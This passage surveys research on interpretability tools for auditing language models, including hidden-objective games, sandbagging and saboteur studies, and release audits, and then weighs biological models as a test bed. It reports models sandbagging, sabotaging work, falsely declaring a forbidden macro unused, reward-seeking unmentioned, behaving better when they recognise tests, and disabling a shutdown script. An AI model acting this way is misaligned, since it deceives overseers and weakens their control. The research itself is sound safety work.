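Audits can also credit white-box tools with information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each case has ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and the rule uses between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that names other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

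The auditor, again a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

D stands for the ten decisions, V for the model's explanation and W for the tool's output. Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets. I measures how much someone who already has D and V can learn from W about Y, the model's answer on a new case X. If the tool only repeats what the explanation reveals, I is zero and the tool cannot help. If I is 0.005 nats, the tool can add at most five percentage points to accuracy.

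| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, with a vote among simple rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

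Gradient methods were the only white-box tools that reliably helped, by about 3 to 5 points. Relevance patching is one of these methods, as is the one Goodfire used to find what its Alzheimer's classifier relied on. Reading a model's own explanation worked better than any gradient method when the explanation was true.

The bottom row of the table gives a harder standard, the score of a short program that collects decision rules consistent with the ten examples and predicts by a vote among them. The program does not use the model's internals, yet it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on models that gave false explanations. It does have the advantage of being given the form of the rule, which a real auditor would not know. Still, part of what the white-box tool added could have come from better reasoning about the same ten examples.

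Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. They scored how strongly each tool's output pointed to each field, then analyzed what explained the differences in scores. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether the rule used the field, and only 3% on which field it was. For the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, the figures were about 2% and 47%. Scores from SAE features distinguished fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance. An SAE feature can accurately represent horsepower without indicating whether horsepower affects the decision.

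The logit lens may have done poorly in the original test partly because the models were damaged. Wang and colleagues found that many of the Pando models had lost some ability to hold a conversation, and they retrained 80 of them on the same rules by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Wang and colleagues report no such relationship for the SAEs, so this explanation does not account for the SAEs' poor results.

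Zhong and colleagues then gave an AI research agent about 25 hours to improve on relevance patching. The agent ran 78 experiments, including some with SAE features and attention, and gained one or two points.

### Comparing a model with other models

Wu and Che (2026) report a more favourable result for SAE-like methods in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. An ordinary SAE lists all the features it finds in a model, and most of them are shared with every other language model. Wu and Che instead learned one list of features from four models together, used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, and trained a small SAE only on what was left over. If the fifth model has an unusual goal, it should appear in that remainder.

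To test this, they planted three harmless objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The relevant feature ranked first in the leftover list in all six runs (three random seeds per model). On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder, which learns a joint feature list for two models. Suppressing the top leftover directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to none, so the models do use those directions.

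But the ranking makes the task much easier than an audit, because Wu and Che sorted the features by how much more active they were on answers that displayed the objective than on ordinary answers. An auditor who already has answers recommending Lunaria Mousse can learn about the objective by reading them. The gap between first and 12th place also makes little difference in practice, because Team 1 in Anthropic's game read almost 200 features in 90 minutes.

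The method also found a group of Qwen's leftover features that nobody had planted, concerning emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing the corresponding direction reduced the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% and left 100 answers on unrelated subjects practically unchanged. Here, too, a reader of Qwen's answers would have noticed the framing, but the atlas adds evidence about where in the model it comes from and evidence that the four other models lack it. The method would miss a goal that all the reference models shared.

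### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every AuditBench model has a fault, so the benchmark doesn't test whether investigators can recognize a sound model, which real auditors also have to do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five versions of Llama 3.3. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other three were sound but had harmless odd habits. A team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

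After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, the team classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three sound models. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. The probes detected deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests, which the black-box methods failed to do. But the probes also gave false positives on sound models, and the team had no good way to tell when to trust them.

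In a further 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, and the team still got only two of the five right. Training a model requires access to its parameters but no understanding of its internals. Taylor and colleagues recommend training for removing sandbagging, where a false alarm does little harm.

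The researchers tried SAEs and probes designed for sandbagging only after the game, when they knew the answers. Both showed some promise, but the researchers acknowledge that this is not strong evidence that the team would have won by using them. The study also included only one team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, which is too few to estimate any method's success rate reliably.

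Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and one researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and classified all five models correctly, which guessing would do one time in 32.

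On its own, the automated tester identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its summaries of thousands of conversations left that evidence out. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues describe no use of SAEs, probes or other white-box tools, so the success came from behavioural testing. Auditors can also learn little from it about subtle sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

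### Reading activations as text

A newer white-box tool has done better than SAEs on the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

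where AR is the model that does the rebuilding. The arrangement resembles an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of active features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs that recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the description to be true, and NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text did not mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur at several neighbouring positions rather than appearing once. But researchers can check this only for claims about the input text, and have to assume that the same holds for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

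For the audit, the team trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents. An automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models. With only the NLA and chat, the investigator sometimes succeeded without any training data, which outside researchers had failed to do in more than 70 hours. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found NLA descriptions connecting the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that linked them. It did not reliably help in any of the settings tested.

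The success rate with NLAs was still low, at 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% without them, according to *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, an account of the study by the software vendor MindStudio. In the earlier example, where 10% of models have a hidden objective, a clean report from an audit with 15% sensitivity would lower the chance of a hidden objective only to about 9%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also adapted the grading rules so that evidence from a model's internals could count as proof of the objective. This is reasonable when the investigator has no training data, but it favours tools that produce such evidence. When the investigator could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped when the investigator had all the training data, apparently because the investigator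 then tended to search the wrong part. The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE, because both of its halves started as copies of the audited model and so already contained what that model had learned.

### Interpretability in release audits

Anthropic has used NLAs on models it was preparing to release. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a task that the model had to complete without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's output referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader or any attempt to mislead one.

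Anthropic used this as evidence that the model sometimes thinks about how a grader will score its work without writing those thoughts down. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, interpretability tools regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was doing something forbidden. The assessment still found no coherent misaligned goals, though it did not rate the remaining risk as negligible. So the finding added detail about the model's behaviour but did not change the overall conclusion.

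The script itself shows that the declaration was false, but the evidence for the motive is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a similar situation in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. They asked it for an odd number while its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The team then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single position. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the NLA's descriptions captured something Opus 4.6 was using, but it does not establish Mythos Preview's motive.

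The best-confirmed finding comes from the release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on Russian being the user's first language. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, and they searched for and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

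The training records are ground truth about where the behaviour came from, whether or not the NLA was right, and they could have contradicted the hypothesis. A developer could perhaps have found the same examples without the NLA by searching for answers in a different language from the prompt, but the NLA gave the team a reason to look.

In another case from that audit, the researchers used one white-box tool to confirm a finding from another. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, also showed the earlier answer outweighing the calculator's. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the position where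 the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but it depends on the NLA having found no earlier sign of deception, and the NLA can miss things.

NLAs also indicated that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. Their descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. The team couldn't directly check whether the model believed it was in a test, so they changed things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations tested, although some differences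 were within the noise.

This supports using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model is suspicious. In one test, which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, probably because the team sampled only 50 positions from very long answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a probe, or asking the model afterwards, might work too.

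### Gains over cheaper methods

The controlled tests allow a direct comparison between white-box tools and the cheaper methods available to the same auditor.

| Models | White-box tools | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, easiest | 46.9% (average of five tools) | 86.6% (scaffolded text completion) |
| AuditBench, hardest | 3.8 points below chat (average of five tools) | Chat alone |
| Pando, true explanations | 79.4% (relevance patching) | 81.8% (the model's explanation) |
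| Pando, false explanations | 78.7% (relevance patching) | 78.5% (vote among simple rules) |
| Anthropic's 2025 game, without training data | 12–15% (NLA) | Under 3% (same auditor without the NLA) |

Only the bottom row shows a large advantage, and it concerns one model with one planted objective. Ordinary SAEs, the tool researchers have validated most thoroughly on biological models, do not lead in any row. Their clearest successes, in the 2025 game and on the AuditBench model that distrusts AI regulation, came from giving the auditor an idea to follow up, and in both cases a black-box method or a text search could supply the same idea. The case that NLAs and gradient methods add something is stronger, but they require access to a model's parameters, which outside auditors rarely have. Developers who have that access usually have the training data too, and searching the training data was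 enough to solve the 2025 game.

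## Which parts of biological validation carry over to audits?

The weak results in audits could be a reason to improve the tools first on models where researchers can find out when a tool is wrong. Kendiukhov, who found that attention in Geneformer reveals little about gene regulation, argues that biological models are the best place to test interpretability methods, including those meant for language models.

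### The case for biological models as a test bed

Toy networks built around a known algorithm are easy to check, but they may lack the complications of networks that learned from real data. The strongest language models have those complications, but they are too large to examine fully, and nobody has known answers to check findings against. Biological models lie between these extremes because they learned from real data and researchers can compare them with biological experiments. The version of Geneformer that Kendiukhov studied has 316 million parameters, few enough for him to remove thousands of features from one layer, one at a time. Cells also contain duplicated genes and parallel pathways, which makes them a demanding test for methods that look for a single cause.

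Kendiukhov wants the field to share a small set of biological models, much as geneticists settled on the fruit fly. Researchers would run attention analysis, probes, SAEs and ablation on the same networks and score each method against the same answers.

He adds that a biological database is not perfect ground truth. Some TRRUST entries may come from studies that inferred regulation from co-expression, meaning that the genes' activity rises and falls together. A method that measured only co-expression would then score well without detecting regulation. To check for this, Kendiukhov kept only the 58% of entries that record whether a transcription factor activates or represses its target, which usually takes a direct experiment to establish. The AUROC fell only from 0.764 to 0.736, so entries based on co-expression explain little of the agreement with TRRUST, although the check used just 33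 known pairs.

Another reason Kendiukhov prefers biology is that a deep understanding of language models could help developers make them more capable. This fits awkwardly with the test-bed argument, because if methods developed on cells carry over to language models well enough to improve audits, they may also improve capabilities.

### Effects that don't add up

His main concrete example is activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites a component's activations with those from another input. Cunningham and colleagues did this with the story about Alice and Bob. Researchers often patch one component at a time and rank the components by the size of the effect. This ranking is trustworthy only if the separate effects add up to roughly the effect of patching all the components at once.

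Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, can each supply the right answer, and that the model scores 10 as long as at least one of them works. Patching either head alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer. Patching both lowers the score to 0, so the joint effect is 10 even though the separate effects add up to 0. If components were ranked by individual effect, a third one that contributed a single point by itself would outrank both heads.

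The error can also go the other way. If the model needs A and B together, patching either one costs 10 points. The separate effects then add up to 20, while the joint effect is still 10. With Y for the score, the discrepancy is

$$R = \big[Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{all patched})\big] - \sum_i \big[Y(\text{intact}) - Y(i \text{ patched})\big]$$

which is 10 when either head is enough and −10 when the model needs both.

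Kendiukhov calculated a lower bound on the size of this discrepancy in single-cell models, after allowing for measurement noise. The bound was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its median was 72.5% of the total effect. If the total effect is 10, a discrepancy of that size means the separate effects add up to either 2.75 or 17.25. He could certify which of two components mattered more for 6.7% of pairs, but for only 0.3% after allowing for this kind of bias.

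He suggests using Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every possible patching order. If either head alone is enough, patching A loses no points when A is patched first and 10 points when it is patched second, so A gets a value of 5, as does B. On his simulated cells, which reflect his own assumptions, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.789 with the true ranking, compared with 0.412 for one-at-a-time effects.

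Kendiukhov did not test any language models, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of problem in several. One was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Removing them lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.8 points, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads raise the preference by 1.4 points when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.1 points when the circuit has been removed.

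Such interactions also make the result depend on how a researcher patches. One option is to run the model on the original input, a, and insert a component's activations from an altered input, a′. The other is to run it on the altered input and insert the original activations. For a component M, the two estimates differ by

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

where Y(a′, M(a)) is the score when the model reads the altered input but M keeps its original activations. If effects simply added up, INT would be zero.

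In GPT-2 small, the head with the largest effect on the altered input (2.575) had an effect of only 0.294 on the original, where it ranked 12th. Four backup heads, which do the same job as the main ones, ranked between 4th and 12th on the altered input but between 15th and 128th on the original. Patching on the altered input is not a general solution, because it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name, which the altered sentence doesn't have.

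The disagreement varies enormously. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor measures how sharply the later computation curves. Similar inputs therefore cause little trouble. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task it was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names and 0.509 when they used different names with no repetition. It fell to 0.15 on that task in the larger GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 on a number task in GPT-2 XL.

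Kendiukhov was therefore right to suspect that the problem extends beyond biology. But his example supports the test-bed argument less than it seems to, because researchers can measure whether effects add up in any network they can patch, without a database or laboratory. They had found the backup heads in GPT-2 by 2023. They also could not have used the figure of 0.725 from single-cell models to predict how serious the problem would be in a particular language model, so they had to measure it in that model.

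Another result from Vaidvanathan and colleagues supports his case more strongly. Researchers often test patching methods on small networks compiled directly from computer programs, because they know exactly how these networks work. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interactions were practically zero. A method could pass all of those tests and still fail on a network that learned from data. Single-cell models contain the interactions, so they are a more realistic test.

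Biological models such as Geneformer do not come with a known mechanism, so biological experiments cannot settle which of two rankings of Geneformer's heads is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard such disputes can be to settle. Two peer-reviewed studies explained the same mechanism in a neural network in conflicting ways, and it took a third study to show that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. An ideal test bed would combine the realistic complications of Geneformer with the known mechanism of a compiled program, but researchers do not yet have one.

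### Where the two settings differ

Some differences between biology and audits would force researchers to change a method. Others don't require a change, but they make the method's results in biology weaker evidence of how well it would work in an audit.

| Biology | Audits | Must the method change? | Is the biological evidence weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts on a known list | An unspecified fault | Partly | Yes |
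| No incentive to conceal | Possible concealment | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow data | Open-ended text | No | Yes |
| One success is enough | Must miss little | Only its settings | Yes, unless researchers report what it misses |

A high F1 score against Swiss-Prot shows that features track known concepts. An auditor has no list of faults to check against and must come up with the right hypothesis, which the F1 score doesn't test. In AuditBench, the investigator often saw a useful feature but never thought of the right hypothesis. Not having a list also affects the choice of method, since a probe needs labelled examples of the fault and an SAE does not.

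Researchers could narrow the gap with a blind game on a protein model. One team could train ESM-2 further on sequences in which one family of enzymes has the wrong amino acids at its active site. Another team, told only that something is wrong, would try to find the fault. Their answer could be checked against how the model was trained, as in Anthropic's 2025 game, and they could also use Swiss-Prot to interpret the model's features.

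**Concealment.** ESM-2 gains nothing by hiding a binding site, but a language model can behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how this nearly misled Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing tests from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Work on proteins could hardly have shown whether this method would succeed, because a protein model has no tests to notice.

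A model can learn to conceal deception without intending to, however. If developers penalise a language model whenever a probe detects deception, training favours any change that prevents detection, including changes that leave the deception intact. Researchers could create the same pressure in biology by training ESM-2 to predict amino acids well while preventing a probe from detecting binding sites. An interpretability method that still found the sites would have passed a test that matters for audits. The experiment would not cover a model that knows about the auditor's tools and plans how to evade them.

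**Protein data is narrower than text.** A protein is a string of 20 kinds of amino acid, and researchers can sample from every known family, but no sample of prompts covers everything people might write to a language model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters raises this problem about Goodfire's recent work on neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and that most neurons have a single describable function.

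This could depend on which texts Goodfire used, so testingthewaters proposes several harder kinds: gibberish, rare words that trigger strange behaviour, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. An auditor needs inputs like these to catch rare behaviour. The post's proposed standard is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

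SAEs and probes run on gibberish just as they do on ordinary prose, so this difference hardly affects the methods, but it greatly affects the evidence. The same problem appears even within biology. Kendiukhov took six methods that score how likely one gene is to regulate another and adjusted the scores using leukaemia cells, so that a score of 0.8 would mean an 80% chance of being right. The adjustment reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.27–0.47 to 0.06–0.08. When he applied the same adjustment to T cells, a type of immune cell, the gap was 0.32–0.42, about as bad as with no adjustment. An adjustment made on T cells reduced it to 0.03 or less.

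The ranking of methods can also change. Attention predicted the effects of silencing a gene in leukaemia cells as well as correlation did, but for activating genes in the same type of cell, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. If a method's reliability doesn't carry over from one type of human cell to another, researchers have little reason to expect it to carry over from models of cells to language models.

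**One success and few misses.** Suppose that a method has a 10% chance of revealing any given pattern that a model has learned. If a biological model has learned 20 patterns that nobody knows about, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A biologist would be happy with a method that finds a tenth of what a model has learned, but an auditor who used the same method on a language model with one hidden objective would miss it nine times out of ten.

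Even the good results on protein models look modest by an auditor's standard. Simon and Zou found features matching 33% of the concepts they looked for, and Parsan and colleagues found features matching 49%. The true sensitivity may be higher, since ESM-2 may not have learned some of the missing concepts. Lan and colleagues also warn of "absorption", in which a feature does not fire on some cases that it should cover. A "deception" feature, for example, might not fire on lies about test results because a narrower feature fires on them instead.

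This difference is the easiest to deal with, because researchers working on biological models could report what a method misses as carefully as what it finds, without changing the method.

### Which way methods have travelled

If biological models were already serving as a test bed for safety, some methods should have moved from biology to language models. Most have gone the other way, as SAEs did. Kendiukhov himself writes that interpretability in biology lags behind work on language models, and that researchers can make progress in biology by applying the newest language-model tools.

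Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural-language autoencoders to Claude models and then used them in audits, without first validating them on a biological model. Validating them on Evo 2 would have been difficult, because the half of the tool that writes English starts as a copy of the model under study, and a copy of Evo 2 could write only DNA.

Activation patching owes something to the life sciences because it is a form of mediation analysis, which statisticians and epidemiologists use to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. To explain interactions, Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite research in which drinking alcohol promoted infection with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in younger people and prevented it in older ones. But this idea came from the statistics of human populations, not from looking inside biological models.

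Work on curved representations is a better candidate. SAEs describe activations as sums of straight directions, so they are poorly suited to curved surfaces. Goodfire found that Evo 2 arranges species along such a surface, which is a reason to build tools for curved structure, and those tools might also help with language models. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, though, so the idea didn't start in biology. Biology added the evolutionary tree, which gave Goodfire known distances to compare with those inside the model, but auditors have no comparable reference for a language model's goals.

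Kendiukhov's work on single-cell models has also produced a method that might be worth exporting. He noticed that when he averaged scGPT's attention over more cells, the highest-scoring gene pairs matched TRRUST less well. A likely reason is that different kinds of cell use different regulation. If a relationship has strength ρ₁ in n₁ cells and is absent from the rest, the average over all N cells is about

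$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

Averaged over 1,000 cells, a relationship of strength 0.5 that is present in only 200 of them would shrink to 0.1. The proposed remedy is to group similar cells, calculate scores within each group and combine them, for example by taking the highest. On brain cells, this recovered up to 1.85 times as many known relationships among the top-scoring pairs, while random groups gave no such benefit. Measured by AUROC, Geneformer's improvement was much smaller, at most 0.06, and the layer that was already best did not improve.

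An auditor faces the same dilution when a hidden objective affects only a few conversations. Grouping conversations by setting before averaging their activations could make traces of the objective easier to see. Nobody appears to have tried this with Kendiukhov's method. Grouping before averaging is also standard practice in statistics, so an auditor could have taken the idea from there rather than from biology.

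### How safety teams choose test tasks

Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, say every project should have a "North Star", which is its real goal, and a proxy task, a stand-in for that goal that researchers can measure on today's models. They consider a proxy task worth using if success at it would make the researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the goal.

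The team adopted this rule after its disappointment with SAEs. For much of 2024, it had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Nanda and colleagues now say they did not know what a lower reconstruction error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from testing the specific prediction that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false.

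They consider auditing games like Anthropic's a good proxy because the players have to learn something new about the model. They also warn against trusting any proxy too much. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception.

For open-ended exploration, they recommend models that resemble the strongest current ones. Toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms do not qualify, because findings from them may be quirks of the setting. Projects on such models need an especially convincing link to the real goal. The same reasoning would apply to ESM-2 and Geneformer, which resemble current language models even less than GPT-2 small does.

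One reader of the post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should work this way, but they expect too many people to do so even without encouragement. The objection is a fair defence of studying biological models for their own sake, but it does not make success on those models evidence about audits.

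Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It had long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts, but according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now focuses on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and to find the causes of past unwanted behaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers.

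Nanda and colleagues prefer to settle on a measurable task early. They report that Lindsey's team usually explores a puzzling behaviour freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly for checking its conclusions at the end. An incident has an advantage over a planted quirk because the behaviour is certainly natural, but its cause is often uncertain, so the team may not be able to tell whether a tool explained it correctly.

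Researchers who work on the real model may also find that they don't need an advanced tool. To learn why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Reading the reasoning and changing the instructions are not white-box methods, so a ranking of white-box methods on protein models would not have included them.

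### Ranking the same methods in both settings

Under DeepMind's rule, a biological test is a good proxy for audits if methods that do well on it also do well in audits. Nobody appears to have published a study that chooses methods by their results on biological models and then tests how well they work in audits, so the argument for using biological models as a test bed is untested.

The existing results allow only a rough comparison of two methods, which is far too few to show a pattern. Gradient methods pointed Goodfire to fragment length in the Alzheimer's study and were also the only white-box tools that reliably helped in Pando. SAEs did well at matching protein databases but poorly in most audits.

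A direct test would rank, say, ten methods once on biological models and once in audits, then compare the rankings. The following ranks are invented.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in biology | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank in audits | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Difference squared | 9 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

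The squared differences add up to 76. With n methods and a difference of d between a method's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 76}{990} \approx 0.54$$

A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. At 0.54, biology would be a useful but rough guide to how methods rank in audits. A safety team that picked the best method in biology would get the fourth best in audits.

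With ten methods, the 95% confidence interval would also be wide, from about −0.15 to 0.88. With 40 methods and the same correlation, it would narrow to about 0.27 to 0.73. Researchers could reach 40 by including SAEs of different sizes and settings, but close variants would probably succeed and fail together, so they would count for less than 40 independent methods.

A fair comparison would also have to use the same part of the network. Simon and Zou found that single activations passed from one layer of ESM-2 to the next matched far fewer concepts than SAE features did. Goodfire reports that single neurons inside the layers of language models are often easy to interpret. Because these findings concern different parts of the network, they don't establish that the ranking reverses in language models.

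In audits, researchers should score each method by how much it improves on the same auditor without it. They should also use model organisms made in several ways, because the training method affects how easily a tool finds a fault. Noise in either the biological tests or the audits limits how closely their rankings of methods can be expected to agree. If repeated biological tests gave rankings with a correlation of 0.8, and repeated audits gave 0.6, the expected correlation between the two settings would be only about √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.69, even if the true rankings were identical.

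Kendiukhov's own standard for single-cell models suggests one more comparison. He asked whether attention added anything to simple statistics about each gene, and researchers could similarly ask whether biological tests add anything to ordinary tests on language models, such as finding features for known topics in text. Such tests are cheap and closer to an audit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the audit ranking has a correlation of 0.54 with the biological one and 0.60 with the one from ordinary language tests, and that the last two have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. The correlation between biology and audits that remains after accounting for the language tests is

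$$\frac{0.54 - 0.60 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} \approx 0.13$$

In that case, the language tests would already give a safety team most of the information about audits that the biological ranking provides, so the team would have little reason to run both.

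## Does commercial work on scientific models produce anything for safety?

Commercial work on scientific models could help auditors even if a method's success in biology is weak evidence of how well it will work in audits. It could fund researchers, produce tools that also work on language models, build a record of claims that outsiders can test, or secure access to the strongest models. Goodfire is the natural company to examine because it sells interpretability to scientific institutions and also studies language models.

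### Goodfire's business

Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put its total funding at $209 million. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company's announcement of the February round, lists scientific discovery and "intentional design" as the two main uses of its platform. Intentional design means using interpretability to shape, debug and monitor AI models.

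Goodfire's scientific partners include the Arc Institute, with which it studied Evo 2; the Mayo Clinic, with which it built EVEE; and Prima Mente, whose model was the source of the Alzheimer's finding. The Mayo Clinic also has a financial interest in the technology, which Goodfire disclosed when it announced the collaboration.

Goodfire does not appear to have published how its revenue or staff time divides between science and language models, and public remarks on the subject conflict. *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, asked whether the company's February funding was a big deal. One commenter replied that training models with interpretability was only one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, which Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, confirmed. Another commenter had heard from people who knew Goodfire well that such training was crucial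 to its sales pitch. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, a post by one of the investors, says the money will expand partnerships in both AI agents and the life sciences. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these sources whether biology pays for Goodfire's safety work or the other way round.

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath writes that he wants people to guide AI models towards human values and to learn from models that know things people don't. Both require tools for reading a model's internals. His most concrete example is interpretability agents, AI systems that investigate another model by themselves. Goodfire needs such agents for scientific discovery, and McGrath hopes they will also become good enough to test language models before release.

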